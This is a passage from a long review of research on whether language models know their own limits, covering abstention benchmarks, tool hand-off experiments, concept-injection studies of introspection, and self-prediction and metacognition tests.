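A model can learn its overall level more easily than it can learn to foresee its weaknesses on unfamiliar kinds of task. The overall level is one number, and every training example contains some information about it. To foresee a weakness, the model has to generalise from about two dozen other kinds of task, which is very little data. The intervals for the benefit of using a model's own results are also wide, so these experiments cannot exclude a moderate benefit. Kim and Moon suggest that another training method might work better.

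Training still helped with deciding which kinds of question to hand to a stronger system. The researchers scored how well the forecasts ranked the kinds of question for this purpose, with 0 for a random order and 1 for the best possible order. Training on their own results raised the three models' average score from 0.10 to 0.59. But most of the gain came from GLM-4.6V-Flash, and Gemma-4-31B gained far more from another model's results than from its own. Across the 26 open models, simply ranking the kinds of question by the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

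### Information that is present but unstated

A model's answers contain information about its weaknesses that its forecasts lack. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, gave no marks, and recorded the probability the model assigned to its own replies. To correct for length, they scored each reply by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For example, if a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the score is its cube root, 0.71. They averaged the scores for each kind of question and applied the same residual analysis to these averages as to the forecasts.

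The resulting correlation with the models' own strengths and weaknesses was 0.26 (interval 0.18 to 0.34), compared with 0.12 for stated forecasts. It was positive for 23 of the 26 open models and rose to 0.36 with all the questions. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions gave −0.01, so the result does not come from the questions themselves. The gap between answer probabilities and stated forecasts was widest in the two proprietary models whose probabilities are available. With all the questions, the correlation was 0.78 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.49 for GPT-6.1 Terra, compared with −0.03 and −0.45 for their stated forecasts.

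The models made their forecasts before attempting anything, but this timing does not seem to fully explain the difference, because the confidence that the open models stated immediately after each answer gave only 0.13. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks vision-language models physics questions about videos, describes a similar gap between the restraint that models encode and the restraint they express.

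Information about a model's weaknesses can be present in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, a researcher can work out from the model's output probabilities where it performs poorly, much as a doctor can detect a fever in a patient who feels fine. In the strong sense, the model itself can use the information when it describes itself or decides what to do. Kim and Moon's evidence supports the claim that the information is present in the weak sense, but only the strong sense amounts to self-knowledge.

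In a first attempt, Qwen3.5-9B was trained to state its accuracy on a kind of task after seeing five of its earlier answers without marks. It learned to predict some of the losses of accuracy particular to it on degraded images, but a different model trained to read the same answers did about as well. Whatever Qwen3.5-9B had learned to report could therefore also be learned from its answers by another model. Neither model picked up the signal for kinds of task. The signal is also too weak to be very useful in practice so far. Handing off questions by answer probability scored 0.11 with five questions per kind and 0.22 with all of them.

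Nearly all these results come from models with written reasoning switched off. Kim and Moon repeated the tests on two models with reasoning switched on, and both gave more realistic forecasts. The share of cases in which their forecasts showed which kind was harder rose from 64% to 78% for Gemma-4-31B and from 21% to 56% for Qwen3.8-27B. When asked directly which of two kinds they would do better on, neither model did better than chance.

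### Flawed questions and missing knowledge

A model may be right to decline a question for reasons unrelated to its abilities. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists six such reasons found in AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 question sets. The question may leave out information needed to answer it, contain a false premise, have several readings or ask for a subjective opinion. The answer may be unknown to everyone or may have changed since the model was trained. All six are facts about the question or the world, and most would apply to any model.

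Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can distinguish a flawed question from a gap in their own knowledge or skill. The distinction matters because a model should ask the user about a flawed question, but search or use a stronger system to fill a gap. The researchers gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions, some of them unanswerable. A model could answer a question or label it as either flawed or beyond its own ability. "Beyond my ability" was the correct label for any answerable question that the model failed to answer correctly, so the questions that deserved this label differed from model to model.

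Ren and colleagues scored each label with F1, which combines the share of cases the model identifies with the share of its labels that are correct. They adjusted for the different numbers of flawed questions and failures. Suppose a model correctly labels half its failures as beyond its ability, but also gives that label to 10% of the flawed questions. Then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 83% of those labels are correct, and its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.83/(0.5 + 0.83) = 63%.

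The table gives some of the results in percent. The top row is a calculated baseline for a model that labels the question as the problem whenever it cannot answer correctly.

| Model | Knowledge: flawed question | Knowledge: own limit | Reasoning: flawed question | Reasoning: own limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always blames the question | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
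| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models are reasonably good at spotting flawed questions and much worse at admitting their own limits. The second claim is better supported than the first, because many of the scores for flawed questions are only slightly above the 66.7% that a model would get by blaming the question every time. Qwen3-8B's results on knowledge questions look very much like the product of that strategy. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are clearly better than the baseline on both labels, so it is possible for language models to distinguish a flawed question from a limit of their own. None of the 18 models tested is among the strongest available in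 late 2026.

Thinking versions of models, which reason at length before answering, were not reliably better at recognising their own limits. On reasoning problems, all five Qwen models in the study did worse in the thinking version. The largest model's score fell from 84.8% to zero, although its accuracy hardly changed, and its two scores on these problems nearly match the baseline. Ren and colleagues suggest that models built for strong reasoning may come to assume that a solution exists, and so conclude that the question is flawed when they fail to find one. On knowledge questions, though, three of the five Qwen models did better in the thinking version. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites a related result from AbstentionBench, where fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at declining unanswerable questions.

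Models can misjudge whether a question lacks information or they lack the ability to answer it. One problem gives a worker's speed at making chocolates only relative to a colleague's, and asks for the total weight they made. Models often introduced symbols for the missing speed and then blamed themselves for failing to find its value. Another question asks which joke somebody removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a certain leap day. It has a definite answer, but models that did not know it often called the question vague.

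Models can also correctly decline to answer a question but give the wrong reason. On one set of hard questions, two models declined about as often when their only way to decline was to say "I don't know" as when they had to give a reason. Deciding whether to answer therefore seems partly separate from explaining why they can't.

Ren and colleagues also trained two small models to make the distinction with reinforcement learning, using mathematics problems that were ordinary, extremely hard or missing a condition. Qwen3-4B's score for recognising its own limits rose from 23.3% to 53.5% on reasoning problems and from 7.6% to 20.7% on knowledge questions. But the researchers had labelled the extremely hard problems in advance as beyond the model, so the model could have earned much of the reward by learning what a very hard problem looks like, which is knowledge of shared difficulty.

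### Abstention in the newest models

The strongest models of late 2026 differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for declining to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right.

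Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly (68%), but its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong and declines or only partly answers the remaining 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. When Carbon commits to an answer, it is right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable.

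A low hallucination rate alone is poor evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can achieve it by declining to answer almost every question. According to Artificial Analysis, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest, at 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it answered no more than about half the questions correctly. It may know fewer facts than its rivals, or it may decline many questions it would have answered correctly.

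Changes between versions of a model can also reflect caution more than self-knowledge. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A model that had become more willing to answer, but no better at telling what it knows, would show the same pattern.

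Results also depend on what counts as declining to answer. *TRAPSBench* counts a reply as an answer if it commits to one, even if it also expresses doubt, so a model gets the same mark for a hedged guess as for a fully confident one.

### Handing off the right problems

For a model with tools, the practical test of knowing its limits is whether it calls a tool for the problems it would otherwise get wrong. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) examined how a suggestion of confidence or doubt affects this choice. They stopped a model just before it finished reasoning about a problem and inserted one of two sentences into its reasoning: "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model then continued and either answered or called a search tool. They tested nine open-weight models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, with up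 to 1,000 questions per set.

The inserted doubt led to more tool calls than the inserted confidence in all 18 combinations of model and question set. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points, and for two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, it was 53 to 70 points. Saxena and Upadhyay also had the models answer every problem without a tool, to check whether they had changed their decisions on the right problems. A change was well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a problem it had failed alone, or switched to answering alone on one it had solved.

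At the median, only 42% of the changes were well targeted. Some of this is expected, because most changes were towards using the tool and the models could solve most of the problems alone, so random changes would often have been unnecessary too. But the models beat random changes by a median of only 2 points. The best result was 18.8 points above random, for Qwen3-4B on one of the question sets, and the worst was 7.9 points below.

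This tests how well a model resists misleading information about itself. The inserted sentence was unrelated to whether the model was right, so a model with good self-knowledge should have followed it on some problems and ignored it on others. A model that always obeys the sentence automatically gets no credit for targeting, even if it would have chosen well without it.

The models' choices without an inserted sentence are more direct evidence. In 17 of the 18 combinations, they called the tool more often on problems they failed on their own than on those they solved, by a median of 5.6 points. The models therefore had some relevant information. Saxena and Upadhyay did not check whether it was about the model or only about which problems are hard for everyone. They also judged a model's ability from a single attempt at each problem, which makes the measured gap less certain.

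A model's willingness to accept help also matters. In another version of the experiment, the tool was a free expert that, according to the prompt, always answered correctly. Calling it had no downside, whatever a model believed about its own ability. The models still answered between 19% and 96% of the problems themselves, depending on the model and the question set.

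## Reporting internal states and tendencies

A model asked how it added two numbers may describe the textbook method of carrying the one, even if it computed the sum another way. An introspective report is faithful if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a language model only because its developer trained it to say so gives an accurate report that doesn't meet the second condition.

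In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) adds two conditions. The report must depend on the state through processes inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register the state in some way before putting it into words. Suppose an experimenter strengthens a model's representation of love and asks what it is thinking about. The model may write "I am thinking about" as a standard opening, then "love" because that is now the likeliest next word. The report is true and depends on the state, but nothing in the model had recognised the state before the word appeared. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this second condition.

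### Sampling temperature and two definitions

In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed a lightweight definition of introspection. They count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. Later that year, Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman and colleagues objected that this definition leaves out privileged access. On their definition, introspection requires a process that gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same or less computation.

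The two definitions differ on whether a model introspects when it infers its sampling temperature from its own text. The program that picks tokens raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature setting, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 to 0.67 and 0.33. High temperatures therefore produce erratic text. Suppose a model writes a paragraph, reads it back, notices some strange word choices and correctly concludes that its temperature is high. The temperature caused the strange words, which caused the report, so this counts as introspection under the lightweight definition. It doesn't meet the stricter one, because another model could read the paragraph and reach the same conclusion with the same amount of computation.

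A model could also reach that conclusion in a way the stricter definition might allow. It computed a probability for each token as it wrote, and a run of tokens with low probabilities would suggest a high temperature. Someone with only the text would need to run the model again to recover those probabilities. A correct answer can therefore come from introspection or from ordinary reading, and the answer alone does not show which. Both count as self-knowledge, but only privileged access is a reason to ask the model instead of examining its output.

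### How concept injection works

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, got round this problem by putting a known state into a model and asking about it. The experiment has five steps:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
2. Do the same with many other words and subtract their average, which leaves a pattern specific to bread.
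3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half the trials.
4. On injection trials, add a multiple of the pattern to the model's activations at the chosen layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply.
5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

If h is the model's original activations and v the pattern, the new activations are h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection.

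A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last rule excludes replies in which the model writes "bread" for no apparent reason and then infers from its own text that something is wrong.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models and first published the results in October 2025. The two most capable, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best, but among the other seven, more capable models were not clearly better. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the nine raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would raise none in 100 trials about one time in 20.

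Lindsey tested whether an injection simply pushes a model towards answering yes by injecting the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. Yes answers did not increase. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about the injected concept. The model still succeeded on 18% of trials when the prompt also invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Without an explanation of the experiment, it gave a reply suggestive of introspection on only 2 of 50 trials when asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual.

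Two further experiments provide evidence on whether introspection is one ability. In the first, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. All nine models performed above chance at both naming a word related to the concept and copying out the sentence, so the injection had not simply replaced what they read. Opus 4.1 did best when the concept was injected at the same layer as before.

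In the second, Lindsey put a random word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 more often claimed to have said the word on purpose, and it sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the concept after the word did not have this effect, so the model seems to compare the word with what it had been about to say. The injection worked best at a layer only slightly past the middle, and Lindsey concludes that several mechanisms support introspection. A difference in the best layer is modest evidence for that, since one mechanism could read different information at different depths.

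### Detecting an injection without identifying it

In March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models detected injections much more often than they identified them. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the content, they should have mistaken "bread" for "toast" more often than for "apple".

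Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. On their account, a model that names the right concept does so because the injection keeps pushing it towards that word as it writes. Three experiments support this:

- They placed the concept word in the conversation before the question. This raised Qwen's rate of correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points, but detection by at most 11.4.
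- They stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but at later injection layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
- They counted the words before Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and correct ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

They also used stricter controls than Lindsey had. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to claim that a researcher had injected a thought into another model as into Qwen itself, so its reports about itself at those layers mean little. At other layers, reports about itself were more common, but at one of these, Qwen also claimed in 29% of coherent replies to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the question about its own thoughts, so a real effect remains, mixed with a good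 deal of general suggestibility.

In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language models in November 2026, asking each what it saw in an image and whether it detected an injected thought. The table compares the earlier results with those of the two models that had the highest detection rates. The studies used different prompts, scoring and injection strengths, and Lederman and Mahowald's two percentages each come from the layer that was best for that percentage.

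| Study | Model | Detects an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 45% | 35% | 3 of 972 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 5% | 0 of 151 |

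Gemma-3-27B is a partial exception to Lederman and Mahowald's account. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked it about injected thoughts, it named the exact concept on 31% of trials. With the same injections, it did so on only 3% of trials when they asked for the first word that came to mind. The question about thoughts therefore elicited the concept more often than the injection's effect on word choice alone did, although a strong default answer to the first-word question could explain part of the gap. None of the other models showed this advantage, but one could not follow the comparison prompt.

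Even Gemma's reports were fragile. Its rate of correct identification fell from 35% to 3% when the image showed an unrelated object, and to zero when the prompt asked about the injection before the image. With stronger injections, it often reported the concept as something it saw. When the researchers added a visual pattern for an absent object while the model processed a photograph, 87% of its captions mentioned the object. Gemma often reported the right content but misidentified its source, which a faithful report must also get right.

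Conversely, a model can name a concept without showing that it detected anything. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, leaving only the concept to fill in. The injected concept was the most likely next word for 49 of 101 concepts in one model and 93 of 99 in another. The injected information was clearly available to both models, but because the claim of detection was supplied for them, the test doesn't show whether either would have noticed the injection.

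### The circuit behind a "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how Gemma-3-27B arrives at its answer. It uses trained approximations of the model's layers to divide the computation into features, each of which responds to a particular kind of content. By default, "gate" features in the later layers push the model towards answering no. An injection activates "evidence carriers" in earlier layers, which suppress the gates, and if the suppression is strong enough, the model answers yes. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates.

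Resetting the main gate features to their values without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers supplied the "yes", the same reset reduced naming of the concept much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Changing the gates therefore mainly impairs detection, whereas stopping the injection early, as in Lederman and Mahowald's second experiment, mainly impairs identification. Together, these results come close to a dissociation in both directions. However, they come from different models, and stopping an injection removes some of the information about the concept instead of disabling a mechanism that reads it.

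The circuit is also evidence that injections do more than push the model towards saying yes. For each of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model readily detected, Macar and colleagues subtracted one concept's pattern from the other's and injected the difference, and then its opposite. The model detected both injections in 23% of the pairs, which could not happen if a single direction in its activations produced every yes.

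Gemma's low detection rate partly reflects a tendency not to claim any internal states. With a weaker injection, it detected only 10.8% of concepts and raised no false alarms. After the researchers removed the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests, it detected 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. A lower threshold for answering "yes" could account for this increase without any improvement in self-knowledge. If the internal signal follows a bell curve both with and without an injection, raising the modified model's threshold until it detected only 10.8% of concepts would reduce its false-alarm rate to about 0.1%, which is hard to tell from zero. The signal may therefore have been there before the modification. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in Qwen and Llama. When these models denied detecting a real injection, their middle layers had often favoured "yes" 10 to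 1,000 times more strongly than without one, but the late layers then suppressed that answer.

The ability to detect injections appeared in a training stage that had a different purpose. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B released versions from each stage. Neither the original model nor the version trained to imitate good replies could tell injections from control trials, but the next version could, after being trained on pairs of replies and rewarded for favouring the better one. When Macar and colleagues repeated this stage with the preferences shuffled, the ability hardly developed. Changing the subject of the pairs did not prevent it from developing. It is unknown why comparing replies has this effect.

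A second circuit study, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), finds a further division. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten labelled words and asked the model which word, if any, they had changed. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use text it had already written, and no other model had to judge the replies. Three open-weight models found the right word in 44% to 66% of trials on average, against 10% for a random choice among the ten. These figures overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary test.

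The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. One group of 32 heads mainly affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer mainly affect which word it picks. The researchers then combined the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the second group's outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word from the second group's run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the first group's run in only 3% to 5%. Macar and colleagues had found that no individual head mattered much for detection. The two findings are compatible if detection depends on many heads together, but the studies used different tasks, and it is not yet clear how the circuits they found are related.

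Even a short report about an injected concept involves at least partly separate processes for detecting a change, locating it and naming it. These processes could still draw on a common store of information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a store, and *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes it as a set of reportable representations in a band of intermediate layers. Several kinds of self-report could share this store as an input and still fail independently.

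### The case that models only detect anomalies

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that neither concept injection nor another popular method establishes introspection in a strong sense. For that, they require both privileged access and what they call second-order computation, in which a model represents something about its own representations. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of its activations passed a threshold. It would detect large injections reliably without representing its own states as states.

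Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used the other method. They sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations as it read them, showed the model examples with their group labels, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did much better than chance, which they took as a sign that it could monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues showed that the task could be done without such monitoring, because a simple classifier given only the initial representation of the input words, before the model had processed them, predicted the labels at least as well. In another version, the researchers derived the groups using labels for whether each sentence described an ethical violation, which the model could have worked out from the text. When they shuffled those labels before deriving the groups, the model's accuracy fell nearly to the level of always giving the more common answer.

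This removes the evidence for privileged access, but does not show that models lack it. The shuffled labels define an arbitrary direction in a model's activations, and a model might have access to some directions and not others. Lindsey found that even very strong injections of random patterns led Opus 4.1 to report a thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

Detecting a concept injection does require privileged access, because the text is the same with and without one. Singh and colleagues object that an injection also makes the model's state unusual, and that the model may be reporting only this. They therefore added trials that changed the text instead of the activations, by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection on these trials too when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection", an understandable mistake because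 neither option described what had happened. But even with a third option for a change to the prompt, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

The result shows that these models do not know where a disturbance came from. Whether noticing one counts as introspection depends on the definition. Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal change as introspective access if the report is accurate, depends on the change and does not simply translate it into words. Singh and colleagues note that a genuine monitor could recognise the content of a state without knowing its source. On a pluralist view of introspection, an anomaly detector could be one of many introspective processes. It would supply very little self-knowledge, though, because it would give only a yes or no about a kind of event that almost never happens to a model outside a laboratory.

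### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

A report of a tendency, such as "I take risks", describes what a model usually does rather than what it is representing now. Lindsey would call this self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for reports of current states. Reporting a tendency is closer to knowing one's weaknesses, except that a tendency need not be good or bad.

In the best-known experiment, from October 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour, using a record of what the first had done. The first model predicted itself better than the second did. Both had learned from the same facts, so the first model must have used information that wasn't in the training examples. Binder and colleagues saw this as evidence of privileged access. The design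 resembles Kadavath and colleagues' crossed-training test, which found at most a small advantage.

In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald offered another explanation. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. Suppose that a model predicts others by working out what it would do. If it agrees with one model on 60% of questions and another on 90%, it will predict them with 60% and 90% accuracy, and the same method will make it right about itself every time. To find a special advantage in self-prediction, a researcher has to plot accuracy against similarity for many pairs of models and check whether self-prediction lies above the trend. Song, Hu and Mahowald found no advantage beyond that explained by similarity.

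A model that predicts itself by working out what it would do still has a kind of privileged access, since an outsider would need a copy of the model to use the same method. But it doesn't need to store knowledge of its tendencies or inspect an internal state. In Lindsey's interpretation of the two studies, models can model themselves better than others can because they have their own learned concepts to work with, which doesn't require awareness of how they process information.

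In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models can describe their own tendencies. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two lotteries. Models trained on the risky choices called themselves risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to risk, and a model trained to write insecure code could state that its code was insecure. The training examples did not describe the behaviour, so the models could not have copied these descriptions from them. Later that year, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models reported the weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from common sense.

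These designs don't show how the report arises. Training on risky choices could make a model more likely to choose risky lotteries and, separately, more likely to use words about risk. The description would then be true without depending on the tendency. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this problem causal bypassing. Atticus Wang and colleagues found that models could sometimes describe a new tendency even when training had only added one fixed vector to their activations. Lindsey takes this as a sign that such self-descriptions depend partly on introspection like that in the injection experiments. But a vector that represents risk could also influence choices and descriptions directly. Researchers could test these explanations by reversing the behaviour in some other way and checking whether the description changes with it.

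### Four tests of self-prediction

The broadest recent evidence that models have privileged access to their own behaviour comes from Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*. They introduced Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks that models have to do without writing out any reasoning:

- predicting a particular word of their own answer to a question, such as the third
- predicting how likely they would be to choose each side of an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length
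- recognising which of several similar questions led to an answer they gave
- writing clues to a secret word from which a fresh copy of the same model can guess it

The researchers chose tasks on which models tend to give different answers, so that a model could not succeed just by predicting a typical response. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But unlike Binder and colleagues, the researchers did not train the other models on the behaviour of the model they were predicting, so the advantage may come entirely from a model's similarity to itself.

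On the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's forecasts of its considered choices were closer to those choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this to show that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But the forecasting prompt told the model to imagine reaching a conclusion after detailed reasoning, which could also have improved its answers by making it more careful. Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, fits this explanation. The forecasting prompt spread that model's attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma, which they think leads the model to consider it more broadly.

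The benchmark is more useful as a test of whether self-prediction is a single ability. Naphade and colleagues conclude that success on one task does not reliably carry over to the others. They report no correlations, but their published scores for ten models give a correlation of 0.56 between predicting words and predicting considered choices, 0.32 between predicting words and recognising questions, and 0.01 between predicting choices and recognising questions. The clue task correlates slightly negatively with all three (−0.13 to −0.30), but every model scored above 90% on it, so there is little variation to correlate.

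With only ten models, even the correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.88, so the scores neither support nor rule out a strong general ability. The scores also depend on more than self-knowledge. Doing well on the clue task requires skill at writing and solving clues, and a model whose answers vary little can predict its own words more easily.

### Familiar names and good confidence

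A model can judge what it knows without inspecting its current state. Lindsey gives an example from earlier work with colleagues at Anthropic, which found that the mechanism a model uses to distinguish people and things it knows about from those it does not appears to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about them. A dedicated circuit responds to the name without first checking whether those facts can be retrieved, much as someone can recognise a face without remembering anything about the person.

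This circuit provides self-knowledge, because which names are familiar depends on a model's own training, so the same name could produce different responses in two models. But if a statement such as "I know about this person" came from the circuit alone, it would not be a faithful introspective report, because it would depend on whether the name was familiar and not on whether the model had the relevant facts. A model may recognise a scientist's name but not know where she was born, and the circuit would then make it more likely to answer when it should decline.

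A model could state accurate confidence by relying only on whether a name is familiar. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 54 of the 60 about familiar names right, but only 6 of the 40 about unfamiliar ones. If it states 90% confidence for every familiar name and 15% for every unfamiliar one, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.875. It only has to sort names into two groups, without checking how it reached any answer. A model can also produce accurate confidence without introspection by using how hard a question is for everyone, or a learned record of success on similar questions.

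Some stated confidence may still rest on something like introspection, for example when it tracks output consistency, which is a property of the model's own processing. But a high AUC does not show which source a model used. To find out, an experimenter would need a test similar to concept injection that keeps the question the same, changes the model's internal state, and checks whether its stated confidence changes too.

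## Studies that measured several kinds in the same models

The four kinds of self-knowledge form six pairs, and the evidence on most of them is thin.

| Pair | Measured in the same models? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Judging answers and placement | Yes, in 20 models | Moran and Whiting took both scores from the same yes-or-no forecasts |
| Judging answers and knowing weaknesses | Yes, in several studies | Many of the scores depend heavily on accuracy |
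| Judging answers and introspective report | Only indirectly | Two games replaced the report with a choice of action |
| Placement and knowing weaknesses | In part | Kim and Moon's models also forecast a typical model's results, but nobody scored these forecasts as placement |
| Placement and introspective report | Not in these studies | |
| Knowing weaknesses and introspective report | Not in these studies | |

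None of these studies correlates the accuracy of models' introspective reports with the accuracy of their confidence or their placement. One practical obstacle is that concept injection requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have only for open-weight models. Most of the models in studies of placement are commercial ones that return only text or token probabilities. To fill the gaps, researchers would have to run both tests on the same open-weight models.

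### Acting on confidence and anticipating an answer

The two games in Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* come closest to comparing confidence with introspection. Ackerman scored only what the models did, because a model trained on human writing can produce convincing introspective prose from memory. The models first took a baseline test of 447 scientific reasoning questions and 500 factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

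In the Delegate Game, a model sees a record of 50 earlier questions showing which ones a teammate got right. It then answers each new question itself or hands it to the teammate, trying to maximise the team's score. Ackerman correlated the model's decision to answer a question itself with whether it had answered that question correctly in a baseline test, controlling for visible features such as topic and length. The highest partial correlation across all models and the four question sets was 0.3. A model could use its sense of certainty well and still score poorly if that sense predicts its errors badly. Ackerman therefore also correlated the decisions with how widely the model had spread its probability over the options at baseline. By that measure, the best model reached nearly 0.5.

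In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question from the baseline test again and learns that its earlier answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. To be sure of giving a different answer, it has to work out what it would have said. Because any new wording changes some answers, Ackerman ran a control in which the prompt said only that the earlier response had been lost. If c is the share of answers that change in the game and n the share that change in the control, the score is

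(c − n) / (1 − n).

A model that changes 50% of its answers in the game and 20% in the control scores 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The best models scored about 0.5 out of a maximum of 1.

A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, by picking an option it finds implausible or by adding noise to its choices. Each strategy would affect the model's accuracy or token probabilities, which Ackerman could check in 12 models, counting thinking and non-thinking versions separately. Nine of the 12 changed more answers than in the control on the reasoning questions, and ten did on the factual questions. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so on both sets in a way that none of the three strategies could explain.

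An interim report on the same games, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, describes how some of these models did at delegating.

| Model | Delegate Game | Second Chance Game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Above chance on all four question sets | Anticipated its answers on both sets |
| GPT-4.1 | Clearly weaker than GPT-4o | Anticipated its answers on both sets |
| Grok 3 | Above chance on all four question sets | Changed more answers, but noise could explain it |
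| DeepSeek V3 | Above chance on all four question sets | No extra changes on reasoning questions; another strategy could explain those on factual ones |

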